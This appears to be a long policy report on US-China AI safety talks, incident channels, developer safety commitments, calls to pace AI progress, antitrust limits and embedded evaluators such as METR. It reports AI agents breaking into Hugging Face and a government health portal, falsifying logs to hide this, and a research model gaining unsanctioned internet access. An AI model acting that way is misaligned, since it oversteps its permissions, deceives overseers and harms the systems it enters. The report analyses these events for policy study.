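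VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which is that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This version puts no specific limit on armed forces, so Beijing could accept Bessent's account, or later deny it, without contradicting anything it has published. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by late November neither side had explained how anyone would check compliance.

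The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it depends on one official's television interview, whereas both governments put the 2024 statement in writing. Both governments may also be keeping their options open. Seven weeks before the meeting, the American defence secretary had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones.

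### Whether the channel works yet

By early December 2026, neither government had published evidence that the incident channel was working. Neither had published a definition of an incident, named the offices at each end, or reported sending a message.

The dialogue has moved a little faster. Both governments count the September meeting between Bessent and He as the first round. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reported that they had settled on 27 November for the second and were preparing for it through the trade-talks process. By early December, no public result from the second round had answered the open questions about the channel.

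Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What counts as an incident

In July 2026, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered these intrusions. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry or power company instead, Beijing would have seen American software moving through its networks and hiding its activity.

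The channel's members would first have to decide whether such an event qualifies. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether an "incident" is a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear which events would trigger a call.

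Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. The Hugging Face intrusion would meet Triolo's low threshold because the company is American. It probably would not meet the one suggested by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, which is serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital. China would have had some interest in hearing about the intrusion either way, since Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face. The Australian breach falls outside both definitions because a channel between Washington and Beijing creates no duty to a third country.

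Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is useful, but victims often cannot tell at first which has happened, so a channel that handled only accidents would require them to know the cause before calling. She thinks the two leaders should hear quickly about a threat to nuclear command systems, but technicians could handle most other incidents.

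### Who answers

Bessent and He are economic officials who can keep a dialogue going and trade favours within it, but neither runs the agencies that examine AI models or investigate hacking. Someone has to be on duty when the message arrives, understand it, and have the authority to get a company to stop an AI agent. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

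Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing lists much the same parts: named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. He adds that the two sides need only accept that they share some vulnerabilities, without first having strategic trust.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' navies and air forces have discussed dangerous encounters since 1998. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the maritime talks continued in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, after a round in Hawaii in May.

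The maritime talks are a flawed precedent, though, because China cancelled them in August 2022 in anger over a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and did not resume them until 2024. An AI channel that Beijing or Washington suspended in every quarrel would be unavailable when an intrusion was most likely to look like an attack.

### Showing that an intrusion was not an attack

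When one government phones another to say "this was an accident", the other learns very little, because an attacker would say so too. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that an American agent in its networks was put there deliberately. If Washington would call it an accident whether or not it was one, hearing this should leave Beijing's estimate at 30%. But suppose Washington also hands over the agent's addresses and account names and shuts down every copy it can find. This would ruin a deliberate operation, but it is easy for a government that wants the intrusion to end. If an innocent government would do this 90% of the time and an attacker 10% of the time, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to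 about 4.5%.

With the same numbers, Beijing's estimate rises from 30% to 79% if no such help arrives. A government that was innocent but slow, perhaps because the company had not told it anything, would look guilty. Once both sides expect a message, a channel that one of them cannot use properly might be worse than no channel. This is another reason to have Triolo's domestic reporting rules in place first.

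Evidence of what happened is also hard to produce. The agents at Hugging Face had falsified logs, so even a developer's complete records might not convince anyone. Records from equipment that the agent could not alter, such as the cloud provider's network devices, would be more convincing. The developer could also regularly send the other side digital fingerprints of its logs, as in the schemes for verifying training runs.

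### Chips, copying and speed

Three disputes surround the talks, and each gives one side a reason to doubt the other's motives.

American controls on advanced chips dominated the Geneva meeting and remain in place. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which affects companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying it. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The US licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, so it could offer chips in negotiations, but Sheehan warned against trading them for safety work.

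The newest dispute is over distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one and gains some of that model's ability at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless", Lim and Kok report.

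The accusation makes both kinds of cooperation harder. American developers will hesitate to explain their testing methods to specialists who might pass them on to a competitor. Chinese developers will hesitate to release logs after an incident if the logs might show where their training data came from. Distillation also creates a safety problem that the dialogue could usefully discuss, because a copied model may gain dangerous abilities without the original developer's safeguards.

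Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to slow down. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Some American developers have begun to support pacing, but Beijing has objected to measures that might stop it catching up, as a freeze at current levels might. The November talks could therefore cover warnings and test methods, but hardly any mutual restraint.

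Bessent's description of the danger may discourage officials from sharing warnings. In the same interview he said that any AI-based attack one sees comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. An official who believed that only the rival's systems misbehave would have little reason to send a warning about his own.

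### Cheap talk and the habit of talking

Most of what the US and China have agreed on AI, including the Shenzhen understanding, is what game theorists call "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and don't commit the sender to anything. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects little change in the competition itself, with companies on both sides still seeking an advantage. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

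R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is also sceptical. The free-market American think tank supports talks, including on crisis channels and military AI, because they would not constrain American companies. It fears that talks will lead to enforceable limits, which China could use to catch up, and notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. The Biological Weapons Convention supports its fear that a rival will sign and then cheat. The naval treaty is a less clear example, since the powers did manage to limit battleships.

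A promise to cooperate, even an unenforceable one, can be enough in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. It should change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Governments that want to avoid fighting over an accident are closer to a stag hunt, so talking may be enough to help. When they are deciding whether to hold back a profitable or militarily useful capability, they are often closer to a prisoner's dilemma and would need verification. This is a reason to expect more from the incident channel than from an unwritten rule about military AI, since a commander who breaks the rule by letting machines make faster decisions may win.

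Supporters of talks between governments do not claim that the talks restrain anyone yet. Sullivan has argued that nothing can replace direct contact between governments, even if it is "quite modest at first". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the US and Chinese governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a working group that starts with information both sides can share with little downside and moves on to technical cooperation if that goes well.

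The next step might be tests for extreme risks, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) would put first. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has run its own evaluations for such risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic found its results similar to his own company's. Testers who have separately reached similar results have something concrete to compare. In a Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri goes further and proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Trager's standards body could turn the answers into rules.

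The dialogue has lapsed once already, when nobody followed up the Geneva talks for two years. In 2026 it continued despite the accusations about copying and a new round of chip restrictions. That is modest evidence that the dialogue will last, because the leaders were on good terms and had a trade truce to protect. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, and a quarrel over its renewal would be a harder test of whether officials keep exchanging warnings when their presidents are not getting along.

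## What AI developers have done with each other and with governments

The models that officials discuss in the US-China dialogue belong to companies. These companies have been making safety promises to governments since 2023, and some of them share warnings or test each other's models. In September 2026, leaders of four of the largest developers said that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. But critics doubted the leaders' motives, and competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking the law.

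### Promises, and how far companies kept them

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit nine months later, explaining how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

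METR, the nonprofit evaluator, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Ten of them had signed in Seoul, so more than a third of the original signatories had not published a framework, the easiest part of what they promised. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but the promise to stop is much harder to check because each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it.

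*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, scored 16 companies on a similar set of promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores were based only on what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it got zero. The low average may therefore reflect secrecy as much as neglect, and rival companies cannot tell which either.

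Companies have also revised their safety promises. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that sorted models into safety levels, and it promised to define level 4 before reaching level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had by then set general capability thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original wording.

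The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Olson's theory of collective action predicts this kind of retreat to promises that depend on others joining in.

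In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to create safety teams and test their models for dangers, but said less than the Seoul signatories about when they would stop developing or deploying a model. Few outsiders have checked how far they have kept these promises. Still, companies on both sides have agreed in principle to test their models, which is useful to the two governments.

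### Sharing warnings and testing a competitor's models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. Companies are more willing to disclose weaknesses when only members see the information, but outsiders can't tell how often they do.

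In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results. In a test of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

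At the time, Anthropic had just cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, accusing it of breaking the terms of use, but it said that access for safety testing would continue. This kept the safety work out of the commercial dispute, a separation like the one McDonnell recommended to nuclear negotiators. The exercise also required fairly little of either company. Because the models were already on sale, neither had to reveal how it trained them or what it was building next.

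### The call to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the US government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

The following month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. About a week later, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to do AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They wrote that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and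 that the world has no means of slowing down together. Early signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Fudenberg and Koh put the later total at more than 1,300.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown that a group of agents could organise attacks nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same flaws could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

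In his view, similar proposals made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
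2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei proposes that companies continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and that the evaluators confirm they have done so.

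Rivals responded within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), repeated his idea that developers should examine each other's models before release. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "the direction is correct" but the "details need working through". Hassabis had proposed a standards body in July to test frontier models before release. None of these responses committed anyone to the second step, which would limit speed.

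From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When the work resumed, OpenAI kept these training runs off the live internet. The pause shows that a leading company can interrupt its most valuable work without waiting for its competitors. But it lasted only 11 days and was meant to fix a security failure, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would hold back for a year while a rival caught up.

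President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's essay, but on 29 September he presented a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, while Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

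Nobody can enforce the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while using different auditors and tests, and nobody could say which was safer. The regular meetings may be the most useful part of the accord if they lead to a shared testing method.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how far AI could take over its own development. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

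### Who would gain from a slowdown

Many critics think pacing would protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to go public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire their own regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

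Suppose evaluators and audits cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be a small expense for a company with revenue in the billions but would take a fifth of a startup's $100 million in the first year, so the requirement would protect incumbents. A limit on how fast the most capable models advance would instead constrain the leader first, as pacing does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Whether rules favor incumbents therefore depends more on their details than on who proposed them.

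Anthropic's record supports both its critics and its defenders. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei could point to costly choices, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, accepts that the cost was substantial. Calvin could point to computing deals worth $500 billion and to a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

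The other common objection is that a slowdown would hand China the lead. In the simplest case, American developers are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers carry on as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. In that year the Americans make six months' worth of progress, so they gain six months of extra time. If they slow by only a fifth, the lead lasts 30 months, but they still gain six months. A leader that slows down alone can gain about as much time as its lead, however much it slows. It gains somewhat more if the follower depends on the leader's ideas, as in Gan's model.

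To get Amodei's extra year or two, the United States would therefore need a lead of a year or two, or China's agreement to slow down as well. This is why he wants Washington to keep its chip controls while American companies slow down. But the controls may also make China less willing to join a slowdown. In Roussel and colleagues' example of unequal rivals, raising the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 95% slightly raises the threshold at which the laggard joins a pause, from 3.7 to 3.9. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei should have written more about raising China's estimate of the danger, and complains that he spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

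According to Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. American critics thought pacing would help China, while Chinese critics thought it would hold China back. Both fears are reasonable, since the outcome would depend on whether the limits or the chip controls had more effect.

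Amodei's third step has four levels, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compares to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. This limit would be hard to verify because, as The New Indian Express points out, satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can see how fast AI is improving itself.

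### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If two developers agree that neither will release a stronger model for six months, customers are left with older models and each company escapes the pressure to improve. Such an agreement resembles a limit on output, even if both developers only want time for testing.

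An agreement between competitors to limit competition may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because an industry cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who said they had to stop competing for the sake of safety would be making a similar argument.

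A company that slows down alone makes no agreement with its competitors, so OpenAI's pause did not raise the antitrust concerns that a joint pause could. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, so the July letter and Amodei's call for legislation are well protected. Cases where rivals publicly say within hours of each other that they favour slowing down are harder to judge. Courts do not usually treat similar behaviour as proof of an agreement, but a plaintiff can use such statements as evidence of one.

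On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Even a weak case of this kind can discourage cooperation, because plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 50 million subscribers $10 each, the companies would owe $1.5 billion.

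Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Altman is right about much of the work, because companies can publish test methods, give evaluators access and examine each other's existing models without agreeing on how fast anyone may develop AI. They need legal protection mainly for the limits on development speed in Amodei's second step.

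In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about cooperation on AI safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption stops courts from examining the conduct it covers, so companies could use a safety meeting to discuss prices or release dates. It may also remain in force after the danger has passed. With guidance, regulators leave the law unchanged and tell companies in advance which conduct they do not intend to challenge. In 2014, for example, American regulators said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns.

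But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers. Congress added a narrow exemption for sharing cyber threats the following year. Guidance would probably be enough for the warnings that Frontier Model Forum members exchange. An agreed speed limit would need more protection, and the most secure protection would be a law that set the limit itself, because the companies would then be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other.

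### Testers before release and evaluators inside

Since 2024, the British and American institutes have tested some frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Testers typically get a nearly finished model for a limited time, try to make it do something dangerous, and report their findings to the developer. In early August 2026 the US government added a voluntary pre-release security review, but its terms remain unclear, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026).

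These tests come late, when a company may already have used a model internally for months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing when they did so. An evaluator working inside the company can examine how it trains a model, watch for incidents, and see unreleased systems. For that reason, Fudenberg and Koh suggested such evaluators to help pacing last.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms, which go well beyond an ordinary test:

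| Kind of check | What the outsider can examine | What stays out of reach | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | A nearly finished model | Training, and most earlier internal models | Depends on the agreement with the developer |
| Narrow investigation (Anthropic's first tier) | Material on one subject, such as biological weapons | Everything else | Anthropic has to approve |
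| Embedded evaluator (METR) | Most of what the company's own risk teams see | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | METR, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions |

METR may object publicly to a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that evaluators may not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially, and that METR has to keep the team's findings from its other staff. Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted more control. Reuters reported that they sought a significant say over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

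Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement, since big banks get whole teams with decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also work for the state, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. INPO, the reactor owners' inspection body, had the backing of a regulator and insurers, while METR's only leverage is its right to publish.

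### What METR could confirm

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on confidential material as well as the public report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR later published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. A reviewer with no legal power can therefore get a company to revise its argument, at least when the company has invited the review.

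The review of 20 October examined a harder claim, that misaligned models (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

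Confidential access changed METR's assessment, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Outsiders can evidently check whether an argument is coherent and whether a safeguard works as described, but they cannot yet establish what a model would do when the stakes were high. For example, if METR thought there was a 10% chance that a model was dangerously misaligned and that its methods would reveal this half the time, finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 5%.

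A judgement based on limited capability also becomes outdated as models improve. In November, METR estimated from inside Anthropic that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This estimate is the closest anyone has come to the measurement needed to enforce Amodei's speed limit, but it is still too imprecise. If an agreement allowed 1.5 times the old rate, METR's range would include both compliance and progress at twice the allowed rate.

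Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration of AI R&D, and METR says the redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. The public has to trust METR on these points. American officials might, but Chinese officials, who would need the same information to keep to a mutual speed limit, have less reason to trust an American nonprofit that an American company chose.

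### When a state decides who may use a model

In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations in April and then offered a restricted version, Fable 5. According to the Greek news site Enikos, the government soon had Fable 5 withdrawn on national security grounds, then approved it at the end of June after modifications.

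A commercial AI model is already a club good. Anthropic had set its own terms for admitting customers, but under the suspension the state decided access by nationality.

When a state bars foreigners from using a model that is good at finding software flaws, it makes the model harder for foreign attackers to use, but it also excludes foreign engineers who would use it to find and fix those flaws. Much of the world runs the same software, so a fix made by an engineer in London or Seoul also protects American hospitals. The restriction therefore reduces the supply of security from such fixes, which is largely a public good.

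The suspension was an instance of the abandonment that Snyder said allies fear. A ban on foreign nationals that made no exceptions would exclude even staff of the British institute that tests American models and shares its findings. An ally that expects more such orders has reason to seek exemptions in advance, pay for its own model, or use Chinese models that it can download and keep.

Trager's proposed standards body would use the same power to exclude, but make access depend on a country's safety rules. A government could then regain access by tightening its rules. A ban on foreigners gives a government no reason to make AI safer, because stricter rules would not restore its citizens' access.
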